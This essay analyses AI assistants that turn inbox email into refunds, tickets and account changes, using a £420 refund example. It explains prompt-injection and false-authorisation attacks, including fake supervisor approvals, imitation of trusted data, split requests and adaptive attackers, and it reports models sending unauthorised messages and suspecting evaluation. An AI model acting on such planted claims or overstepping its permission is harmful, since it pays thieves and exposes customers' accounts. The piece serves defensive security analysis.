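# AI assistants that turn inbox messages into tickets, refunds or access requests: where the trust boundary falls and who is accountable

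## How a message becomes a ticket, a refund or an access grant

An inbox assistant is software that uses a large language model to read messages sent to an organisation and start work in the organisation's other systems. It may open a ticket (a record of a job for a team to do), pay a refund, or change who can get into an account. Companies connect these assistants to customer-support addresses and internal IT help desks. Anyone who knows the address can write to the assistant, which acts on the message using permissions the sender does not have.

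Commercial products already handle the whole process from message to refund. The vendor of Fin, a customer-support assistant, says it can look up an order in Shopify, check the return window against the shop's policy, calculate a partial credit and issue the refund through the payment company Stripe, all in one conversation and without a human agent. This sales description doesn't include how often Fin pays the wrong person.

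An imaginary retailer's support inbox receives 2,000 messages a day, 200 of them refund requests. The retailer lets its assistant refund up to £50 without human review. One sender asks for a £420 refund to a card the retailer has no record of, and writes that a supervisor has already approved it. Another asks the retailer to change the email address on a customer account. Either sender could be honest, because banks replace cards, people abandon old email addresses, and supervisors sometimes approve things by phone and forget to record them.

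### From the inbox to the payment system

The assistant starts when the £420 message arrives. Microsoft says that in Copilot Studio, its product for building "agents" (the industry's word for assistants that act as well as answer), a new email can start the agent without a user typing a request. No employee has to open the message first, so a stranger can decide when the assistant runs and what it reads.

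Ordinary software then splits the email into sender address, subject, body and attachments, and may fetch the matching customer record. Sender addresses are easy to forge if the mail server does not check them. Even a genuine address shows only that the sender can use that mailbox.

Next, the language model reads the parsed message together with the retailer's instructions. Microsoft says the agent chooses its next step using those instructions and the "payload", the data that came with the triggering event. The instructions are often plain prose. Intercom, the company behind Fin, advises customers to write almost everything as natural-language instructions and reserve formal IF/ELSE branches for mutually exclusive major paths. This makes procedures easier to write, but it also means that the £50 rule may reach the model as an English sentence a few lines away from another about a supervisor's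 approval.

If the model concludes that a refund is due, it produces a tool call, which contains the name of a function and the values to run it with. Here, those are a refund function, an order number, the amount 420 and a card. The surrounding software can check the call's form, such as whether the amount is a number, but not whether the retailer owes anyone £420. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) separates two controls that developers tend to confuse. Capability gating determines which tools an assistant has, while per-call authorisation determines whether a particular call, with its values, may go ahead. He read the public code of three widely used toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that all three provide the first control by default and none provides the second. He tested no live service, and developers can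 add the missing check themselves. He is also an independent researcher proposing his own control for this purpose. Still, a retailer that relies on the defaults and adds no check lets the model decide whether to issue a refund and for how much.

The call then reaches the payment system under a login. This is often a service account, which belongs to software and has its own permissions, but it can also be a person's account. Microsoft warns that event triggers in Copilot Studio use the credentials of whoever created the agent, so that every action happens "as you". If the retailer had built its assistant this way, the payment log would show a stranger's refund as the action of the employee who set up the assistant months earlier. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand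 and the United Kingdom, says that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave audit logs that look legitimate, so the victim notices later.

The payment system applies its own rules last. It may check that the order exists, that the refund does not exceed the original payment or a set limit, and that this login is allowed to issue refunds. If the call passes, the system sends the refund.

The retailer could write its £50 limit into the assistant's instructions or set it in the payment system as a rule attached to the assistant's login. The payment system would enforce the limit whatever the model concluded about the supervisor, while the written instruction would work only as long as the model read the situation correctly.

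### The parties, and what each of them can check

Five parties have a stake in the £420. The sender wrote the message. The vendor supplies the assistant, or the model inside it. The operator, in this case customer support, connected the assistant to the inbox and gave it tools. The workflow owner is responsible for the receiving system, meaning the ticketing, payment or identity system that carries out the assistant's requests; for refunds, that is the payments team. The fifth party is whoever bears the loss, which is the retailer for a bad refund but, for a bad change of email address, a customer who took no part in the exchange and may not hear of it for days.

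*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, arranges similar parties in layers, with a human user at the top as the source of legitimate authority, followed by the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents and finally the tools. The scheme fits an office worker who asks an assistant to tidy her calendar. It fits a support inbox less well, because the human whose request starts the work is a stranger with no authority over the assistant, and his request therefore arrives as untrusted content. Surapani and colleagues do recognize that an inbox is both something the assistant reads and a source of hostile instructions. But the retailer cannot tell the assistant to disregard requests in emails, because acting on them is the assistant's job.

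A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, so somebody has to check them there. The check involves both authentication, which establishes who sent a request, and authorisation, which establishes that this sender may have this action performed. A customer who has logged in with a password and a code from her phone has authenticated herself, but that does not entitle her to £420. Similarly, the assistant's login proves to the payment system that the call came from the assistant, but not that the person who prompted the call had any right to the money. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat a model's decision to call a tool as a proposal that another part of the system must still authorise.

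An embedded command or a false claim in a message can produce a bad proposal. An embedded command is a passage addressed to the assistant that tells it what to do. It is the best-known form of prompt injection, which is content that makes a language model act against the wishes of the people it works for. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes this form as malicious content that tries to override the instructions an AI system has received. A false claim is an untrue statement that would justify the request if it were true. The £420 message contains no embedded command, but its sender may be making a false claim. He doesn't need to override the retailer's rules, because his claim seems to satisfy them.

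### The confused deputy

Computer security has long called this kind of failure a "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so it could record which language features people used. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

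Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of whoever ran it, and being unable to specify which one it was using for a given file. The engineers first added a way for the compiler to switch between them. This worked here but scaled badly, because some programs needed more than two authorities and files were not the only things that needed protecting. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. Anyone can type the billing file's name, but a user who isn't allowed to write to that file has no capability for it to give the compiler.

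The sender of the £420 message is like the user who typed the file name. The card number and order number he supplies are only names, and all the authority comes from the assistant.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes through distributed systems, turns the story into a definition with four conditions. Let U be a user, D the deputy, and (o, r) an operation o on a resource r. A confused deputy occurs when:

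1. U lacks the privilege: (o, r) ∉ Priv(U).
2. D holds it: (o, r) ∈ Priv(D).
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

The £420 refund meets the first condition, because the sender cannot issue refunds himself but has sent a request for one. Whether it meets the second depends on where the retailer put its £50 limit. If the limit exists only in the assistant's instructions, the login can still pay £420, and an email that gets the model to ignore the limit is enough. If the payment system enforces the limit on that login, the second condition fails and no email can extract £420 in one payment, though a dishonest £50 refund is still possible.

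The definition is too broad, though. Customers never have the privilege of issuing refunds, so an honest £30 refund for a broken kettle also meets all four conditions. So does the compiler's routine entry in its statistics file, which the engineers wanted written but the user could not have written himself. The purpose for which somebody granted the authority separates the good cases from the bad, and the four conditions leave it out.

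One popular remedy, which runs into the same difficulty, is for the assistant to act with the requester's permissions instead of its own. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies it to an employee who asks an assistant for everyone's salary, when the assistant can read the personnel database but the employee cannot. This is sound advice inside a company, where each employee has permissions to look up, but a member of the public has none in the retailer's payment system. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from issuing refunds, but the retailer has decided that paying small refunds quickly is worth some risk. It therefore needs to check, using facts the sender did not supply, whether its refund policy entitles the sender to the payment.

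In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it processes instructions and content as a single run of text. He advises designing the system as if the attacker could directly use every tool the assistant holds. For the retailer, that means treating the assistant as a website form that lets anyone send £50 to any card without proof of purchase. If the retailer would not publish such a form, it needs a check other than the model's judgement before a refund is paid.

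### Three actions, and how far each can go

How closely an action should be checked depends on what happens if it goes wrong. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk by whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The guide includes large refunds among the actions that a human should oversee until there is more confidence in the agent. These criteria are sensible, but they apply to one action at a time, and much of the danger with an inbox assistant comes from what an action triggers.

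A refund is the easiest of the three to reason about because it has an amount, which the retailer can cap. Money that has reached a thief's card seldom comes back, so the retailer has to rely mainly on the cap to limit its losses. A cap of £50 per refund is weak on its own. If the assistant paid all of the day's 200 refund requests at the limit, the retailer would lose £10,000, and an attacker could increase the number of requests by sending more email. The sender who wants £420 could also ask for it in nine instalments, each within the limit. A second cap, per customer or per day, would prevent much of this. With both in place, the retailer can work out the most it stands to lose before the assistant pays any refunds. A refund also triggers little else, and it ends up in the accounts, where somebody may eventually query it.

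Opening a ticket is plainly the safest of the three actions in terms of reversibility and direct loss. It takes almost no effort, and someone can close the ticket in a minute. Many operators would let an assistant open tickets before they let it do anything else. But people and software act on tickets, partly because they come from inside the organisation. Suppose the assistant declines to pay the £420 and instead opens a ticket for the payments team with the summary "refund of £420, approved by supervisor". The stranger's claim now appears in the retailer's own system and format. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the agent that receives a request treats it as sanctioned because of where it came from. The paper adds that this weakness is not peculiar to AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in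 which an attacker starts from an assistant that sorts support tickets and reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attacker gets in through a compromised scheduling add-on rather than the text of a ticket, and the organisation had checked permissions only once, at start-up, instead of at each request. The same path to the refund agents would be open to an attacker who used the text of a ticket.

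An access grant gives someone the use of an account or a system. Changing the email address on a customer account is an access grant, even though it looks like clerical work, because password-reset links go to that address. The retailer can restore the old address in seconds but cannot undo what the new holder did in the meantime, such as reading the customer's home address or spending her store credit. An access grant also has no amount to cap. Unlike a ticket or a refund, it can be used to obtain more access. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that attackers did this in 2026, when an email change led to a password reset and then to the loss of the account.

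Changing a customer's email address can also affect where money goes. Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments* explains that when a customer has paid by bank transfer and Stripe cannot work out which account to refund, it emails the address in the customer's record to ask for the details. If the retailer copies a fraudulent new address into that record, a later, genuine refund could go to the wrong person, even though every check on the refund itself would pass. So the second message in the retailer's inbox, which doesn't mention money, deserves more suspicion than the demand for £420.

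The Australian guidance is stricter than any of the above and recommends agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Changing an account's email address clearly doesn't qualify. Whether small refunds qualify is debatable, and creating a ticket qualifies if one considers only the ticket itself.

### Where to check, and who answers

One of three checks should have stopped the £420 refund. The assistant could have recognised that the claim was unsupported and declined to propose the refund. The payment system could have rejected the call because of its amount or destination. A member of staff could have looked at the proposal and phoned the supervisor. These checks differ in expense, delay and the number of honest customers they turn away, and each rests on a different assumption about who can be relied on. The retailer first has to decide where the check should sit.

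The other question is who is accountable when the check fails. The vendor can point out that the retailer chose the tools. The support team can point out that the payments team accepted the call, and the payments team can reply that the call came from an approved login. The Australian guidance warns that when several agents share a task such as approving payments, it becomes hard even to establish which component or design choice caused the error. Hardy asked "Who is to blame?", and his answer makes it hard to fault the program. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler a licence to write in SYSX. To notice the problem then, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

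## Hidden commands and false claims

The assistant could do the checking itself if it could separate the instructions it should obey from the text it should only read. Older software can do this. With a parameterised query, a shop's website passes a customer's name to its database in a slot reserved for data, and the database never runs the contents of that slot, even if the customer has typed a database command into it. Telephone engineers fixed a similar problem in the 1980s. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the network carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could work the switch by whistling into the phone. Signaling System 7 prevented this by giving the signals a separate channel.

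A language model reads rules, records and emails as a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token, with no slot reserved for data. David C therefore thinks it very possible that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed injection attacks on databases.

Vendors train their models to give some parts of the sequence more weight than others. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, summarises the vendors' documents as a ranking of authority. The developer's instructions are near the top, the end user's messages are in the middle, and retrieved documents and tool outputs are at the bottom, with no authority. Models only tend to follow this ranking after training, so they can get it wrong. The ranking also fits a support inbox badly. A customer who types "please refund my kettle" into the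 shop's chat window counts as an end user, while the same words in an email count as a document, even though the retailer wants to refund the kettle in both cases.

### How the problem reached email

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the usual attacker was a person typing hostile text into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered attackers other than the user. When an application fetches web pages or emails and feeds them to a model, whoever wrote them can reach the model remotely. Greshake and colleagues named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat feature, on code-completion tools, and on applications they had built for the purpose. They found, for example, that text on a web page could influence the chat assistant in Microsoft's browser even when a person looking at the page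 could not see the text. They also listed email as a delivery route, since an attacker can send a message instead of waiting for an assistant to find a page.

Their scenarios usually include a victim, such as an office worker whose own assistant acts against her interests after reading a planted instruction. Some later defences need such a user because they compare what the assistant does with what she asked for. That comparison isn't possible with the £420 email, because the stranger is the only person asking for anything.

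### The £420 message in two forms

If the sender of the £420 email had used an embedded command, he would have added a passage below his complaint telling the assistant that the refund limit no longer applied and ordering it to pay. The email the retailer actually received has only the claim about the supervisor.

If a perfect filter deleted every command from both versions, the one with the embedded command would become an ordinary request for more than the limit, which the assistant should refuse or pass to a person. The other would lose at most the words "please refund me". It would still say that the customer returned the order, that their bank replaced their card, and that a supervisor agreed to £420. An assistant doing its job would correctly read those statements as a refund request, because honest customers write that way too. The filter could only prevent this by deleting the claim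 about the supervisor, and it would then also delete that claim from the messages of customers for whom it was true.

An embedded command succeeds when the model is wrong about who may give it orders. A false claim can succeed even when the model is right about that, because the rules may well allow a supervisor to lift the limit, and the model's mistake is believing that one did.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people with a plausible story. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The sender hid the attack's aim among routine work items and told the assistant that it had full authorisation. In testing, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI writes that, for a filter in front of the assistant, detecting such a message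 becomes the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

That email combined a command with a false claim, which is typical. Damianakis and Psounis labelled thousands of attack texts from public collections and found that attackers usually combine several techniques. The researchers treat the apparent source of an instruction and the reason it gives for complying as separate mechanisms, though an invented approval from a supervisor can supply both.

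Several experiments have tested customer-service agents with false claims and persuasion. In a case study from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a test environment for attacks on AI agents, company policy capped store credit at $100 per incident. Hoping to get $325, the attackers planted fake manager approvals in the case notes and order data before the conversation began. The agent, running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, cited one of those approvals in its reply to the customer. This closely resembles the £420 email, except that the false approval was already in the company's own files.

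Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, built an automated attacker that poses as a customer and uses its knowledge of the refund or cancellation policy to argue its case. It did better than standard methods such as emotional manipulation. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, ran 100 attack scripts across ten kinds of customer service and five models. Airline support was the easiest to exploit, so a low failure rate in another industry is weak evidence that a shop's assistant is safe. The most consistently effective technique in Zhang's tests was splitting a request into pieces, which defeats any check that judges each piece alone.

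### Emails that differ in one clause

In real attacks, it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the false claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tried to isolate its effect. They used a language model to generate 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in only one clause. In one version, the clause claims an authorisation that nobody gave, for instance that company policy has already cleared the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other, it makes a neutral remark, such as that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contains the vocabulary of a typical injection.

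They ran all 8,400 emails through Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two Meta classifiers that score text for signs of injection. They measured the result as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen email with a false authorisation higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59, so Prompt Guard, if anything, tended to rate the neutral emails as slightly more suspicious. The test is a little unfair, because Meta trained these classifiers to detect injection patterns and they had no information about what the user had permitted. But a retailer that relies on such a filter to catch the £420 email is using it for the same task.

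Next, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave the emails to an assistant that could send mail. In some runs the user had only asked for something like an inbox summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. In others she had told it to reply. They compared LLaMA-3.3-70B, a general model from Meta, with SecAlign-70B, a version of it trained further to resist prompt injection. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the assistant sent an email.

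| Model | Reading only, neutral clause | Reading only, false authorisation | Replies allowed, neutral clause | Replies allowed, false authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 49.8 | 54.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1 | 88.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

The false authorisation made little difference. It raised the rate of unpermitted sending by about four percentage points in the general model and three in SecAlign. The more basic failure was that both models often sent mail the user had not asked for, even when nobody claimed she had. The table is therefore not good evidence that false claims are powerful.

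It is better evidence that training a model against injected commands does not teach it the limits of its permission. On 4,300 emails containing injections that people had written for a public contest, neither SecAlign nor the general model sent anything. But when told to flag suspicious emails, SecAlign flagged only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the general model.

The assistant also had instructions to send mail directly when appropriate, without asking the user first. The figures are therefore probably too pessimistic for a cautious personal assistant, but a refund assistant that works without staff has much the same instructions.

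False claims succeeded far more often once an attacker could revise them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took 150 scenarios in which the user had not authorised sending, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the attacker, write emails to an assistant running on the same model. After each failure, the attacker received a judge model's explanation of how the assistant had treated the claim and tried again, up to 15 times in each of three separate streams. At least one email succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% (one scenario) for the original emails.

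Those two figures are not directly comparable, because the attacker had up to 45 tries and had read the assistant's instructions. Still, its first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so most of the gap came from a better story rather than persistence. The successful stories mainly relied on the assistant assuming that words attributed to the user really came from her. The assistant could recognise a third party's claim when an email merely said she had agreed, but when an email appeared to reproduce one of her earlier messages, the assistant tended to treat the words as her own instruction and could not check whether she had written them. The best emails also worked, unchanged, on GPT-5.4 (63.3%), GPT-5.2 (89.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%).

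Attackers did worse when they were allowed to argue but not to invent approvals. They rarely persuaded Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that number with caution because the attacking model kept inventing approvals anyway.

Assistants also overstepped when nobody was attacking them. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do one thing it was allowed to do, such as updating a tracker, and one it was not, such as confirming a commitment to an outside company. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had explicitly said that external messages needed her approval, GPT-5.2 still sent the message in 12% of scenarios, and the other two never did. A retailer's assistant faces the same mix of requests when a customer asks in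 one email for a £30 refund and a new address on her account.

A record of past requests also helped. In 300 further scenarios, a user had delegated one kind of task and a colleague then asked for another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 29.9% of the time without any history, but only 7.0% of the time after a run of legitimate requests from that colleague. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 improved less, from about a third to about a quarter. Many people who write to a support inbox, however, have no such history.

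All of these scenarios were synthetic, and none involved a shop's refund desk. The models also differ too much for any single percentage to describe AI assistants in general.

### Five things a request can misstate

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain the failures with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On her account, whether it is right to pass on a piece of information depends on the norms of the setting. A doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe such a flow: the sender, the receiver, the subject (whose information it is), the information type and the transmission principle, which is the condition that permits the flow, such as consent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the scheme from passing on information to taking actions. Applied to the £420 email, it looks like this:

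| Parameter | Question | Value the retailer must accept | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | The customer who placed the order | Somebody else has her order number |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The same customer, on a new card | The card belongs to a thief |
| Subject | Whose interests are at stake? | The retailer's and this customer's | Another customer is owed the refund |
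| Information type | What is the request really for? | A refund on a returned order | Nobody returned anything |
| Transmission principle | On what authority? | A supervisor's approval | No supervisor approved it |

The supervisor appears only in the last row. Even if he did approve £420 for this order, the retailer still loses the money if a thief then supplied the card, and checking only the approval would not detect this.

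Under the scheme, embedded commands also resemble false claims. An order to ignore the refund limit supplies a false transmission principle, and text disguised as a message from the system supplies a false sender. The difference still matters in practice because a filter can look for the wording of a command but can't use wording to catch a false approval written exactly like a true one.

Contextual integrity does not determine which norms are right, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that people delegate to assistants in casual, ambiguous language. The retailer is better placed here than most users because it has a refund policy and can write down who may make exceptions.

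### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. For the £420 email, the argument runs as follows:

1. There is a possible situation in which the refund is appropriate, because a supervisor approved it.
2. There is another in which nobody approved it, and an attacker can send the same email.
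3. The assistant cannot check the approval, so everything it observes is the same in both situations.
4. The assistant's decision can depend only on what it observes.
5. It therefore pays with the same probability in both situations.

In their formal version, *w*⁺ is the good situation and *w*⁻ is the bad one. In any situation *w*, the assistant observes *O*(*w*) = (*z*(*w*), *u*(*w*)), where *z* is the evidence it has verified and *u* is everything it has not verified. If *O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻), the assistant pays with the same probability *p* in both. It wrongly pays the attacker with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest customer with probability 1 − *p*. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. For example, an assistant that pays 20% of such requests pays 20% of the attackers and refuses 80% of the honest customers.

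The mathematics is simple and I see no way around it once the premises hold.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not prove that two indistinguishable situations exist in every deployment. Whether they do depends on what the assistant can verify and what the attacker can control.

Adding the two probabilities also treats both errors as equally bad, which a retailer would not. Suppose that paying a liar costs £420, while holding up an honest customer costs £10 in staff time and annoyance. If *q* is the share of such claims that are false, paying is cheaper on average only when 420*q* < 10(1 − *q*), or when fewer than about one claim in 43 is false. The retailer seldom knows *q*, and *q* will rise once people learn that the claim works, so the sensible policy is to hold every unverified claim of this size.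 This is consistent with the theorem, but it makes some honest customers wait.

The argument also covers cases where all five parameters are correct. An attacker can still influence the assistant's judgement of what is legitimate, for example by describing the harm a delay would cause. Such a story may justify acting if it is true, but is itself the attack if it is invented. This is a serious problem for a personal assistant with broad discretion. A refund desk can avoid much of it by not letting the assistant pay people because their stories are sad or urgent.

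### Looking the approval up

Now suppose that the retailer's supervisors enter every approval above £50 in a log that customers cannot write to. The assistant's verified evidence now differs between the two situations, because only one has a log entry. The retailer can pay the honest customer and refuse the liar. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that a trusted verifier removes the ambiguity for that pair of situations. They reply that attackers can invent an open-ended range of contexts, while each means of verification covers only some of them.

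That reply is strong when an assistant may do almost anything by email, but much weaker when the assistant pays refunds, which depend on only a few facts: the order, the return, the amount, the card and the approval. The retailer could record each one, and the impossibility argument would then apply only to facts the retailer had failed to record.

The assistant still cannot distinguish honest customers whose approval was never logged from liars. The retailer can rule that an unlogged approval does not count. This gives the assistant no new evidence of what the supervisor said, but it changes the norm, so that paying without a log entry is no longer appropriate. The customer has to go back to the supervisor, which is a tolerable nuisance.

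The assistant must also trust the record over the customer. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated customer-service conversations, gives an honest and a dishonest customer the same order, product and return. The honest one wants the refund on a gift card already on file. The dishonest one wants store credit or a new gift card sent to an outside email address, with no matching approval on the account. When the agent objects, the dishonest customer suggests that its view of the account may be out of date. This is plausible because records do lag, but an agent that accepts it has replaced verifiable evidence with another claim it could not check.

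A record's reliability depends on controlling who can write to it. The attackers in the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* case study put false approvals in case notes and order data, where real ones might reasonably appear. If the retailer's assistant copies customers' statements into case notes and later consults those notes, a sender can add false claims to the record without direct access to it.

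Looking up a claim in a reliable record can still fail if the model reads the result as text. The result enters the same sequence of tokens as the email, so an email can imitate it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested messages that contained no commands but were laid out to resemble trusted data, such as a sender's name or a tool's response. Ordinary software would have treated the imitation as part of the message because its punctuation did not match the real format, but language models are less strict about such differences. With data in JSON, a common format for exchanging records, six models returned the false values in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks.

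In simulated office tasks on GPT-5.2 with no added defence, 49.1% of 108 false-data attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 embedded commands. Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108. Most of the other defences Choi and colleagues tried still let through between 22.2% and 45.4%, and only a strict system that tracked where each value came from stopped them all. Developers appear to have made real progress against embedded commands, at least the familiar kinds, but much less against false data.

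Whether the sender can fake approval for the £420 depends on what checks the approvals log. If the model reads the result of the log check alongside the email, the sender may be able to fake that result in the email. Nothing the sender writes can change the outcome if ordinary software looks up the order and compares the amount and card with the logged approval.

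## The case for drawing the boundary inside the assistant

An approvals log covers only the facts that somebody thought to record, whereas the assistant reads the whole email. It can detect that a customer complaining about a kettle has quoted the order number for a pair of curtains, even if no rule covers that mismatch. A check inside the assistant also takes little work for the retailer. When a vendor makes its model harder to manipulate, every tool connected to that model becomes safer, with no changes by the payments team and no delay for honest customers.

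A vendor can build this check by training and filtering the model until it seldom follows instructions in a hostile message. Alternatively, a developer can assume the model will sometimes follow them, and split the assistant so that the part that reads the email cannot issue refunds.

### Training, marking and filtering

OpenAI uses a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models automatically and train them to resist the attacks while still finishing legitimate tasks. Developers can also mark untrusted text, for instance with tags, and instruct the model to treat it as data. Classifiers such as Prompt Guard can screen each message before the assistant reads it. Large vendors use several of these measures together. Microsoft combines hardened instructions with a marking technique called spotlighting and a detection service called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back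 as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

The latest models resist embedded commands much better than their immediate predecessors. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a figure of 0.21% for the next model, Astra. However, OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train Astra, so the test may overstate its resistance.

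Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, describe one competition. Gray Swan reuses attacks from the competitions as a benchmark covering harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments. On 1,810 of these attacks, OpenAI puts the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for Sol.

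Anthropic's results are lower still. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from any other company in that comparison, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The comparison also lists a rate of 20.0% for Sol, while OpenAI reports 27.0%. The two companies evidently didn't run identical tests, so the rates of 8.5% for Astra and 2.0% for Opus 5 don't show that Astra is four times as easy to hijack.

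Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test included, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic calls Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and finds this more exciting than its other scores (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Those scenarios aren't a random sample of what attackers try, but even if they were, no successes in 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

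A perfect score can also disappear when the test changes. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in early 2026. Later that year, Gray Swan tested Opus 4.8 with an adaptive attacker, a program that changes its approach when it fails. According to VentureBeat, the program succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in coding (2.09% with safeguards on) and about 31% in a browser without safeguards. The attacks in the competition benchmark had succeeded against the same model only 0.5% of the time. The settings differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap, but a retailer that saw only the 0.5% figure would have underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

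Models may also behave differently in a test than at work. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that suspicion of being under evaluation appeared in both models' outputs more often than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

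### Two hundred attempts

A success rate of 0.5% seems negligible until one remembers that anybody can write to the retailer as often as they like. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The retailer receives 200 refund requests a day. If an attacker sent that many emails, each with a 0.5% chance of success, the result would be:

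1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success. At Astra's 0.21%, he would still have a 34% chance.

Attempts are not really independent, however. The table shows how much this matters by comparing published measurements with the rates the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier.

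| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

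The rows come from different tests, so they do not show a trend across models. But the formula predicts too many successes in every row, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 200 shops use assistants, and attacks on them succeed 0.5% of the time on average. If all the assistants are equally weak, an attacker who makes 200 attempts on each will break into about 63% of the shops. If attacks always succeed on one assistant and never on the other 199, the average is the same, but the attacker will break into only one shop, or 0.5% of them, however many attempts they make.

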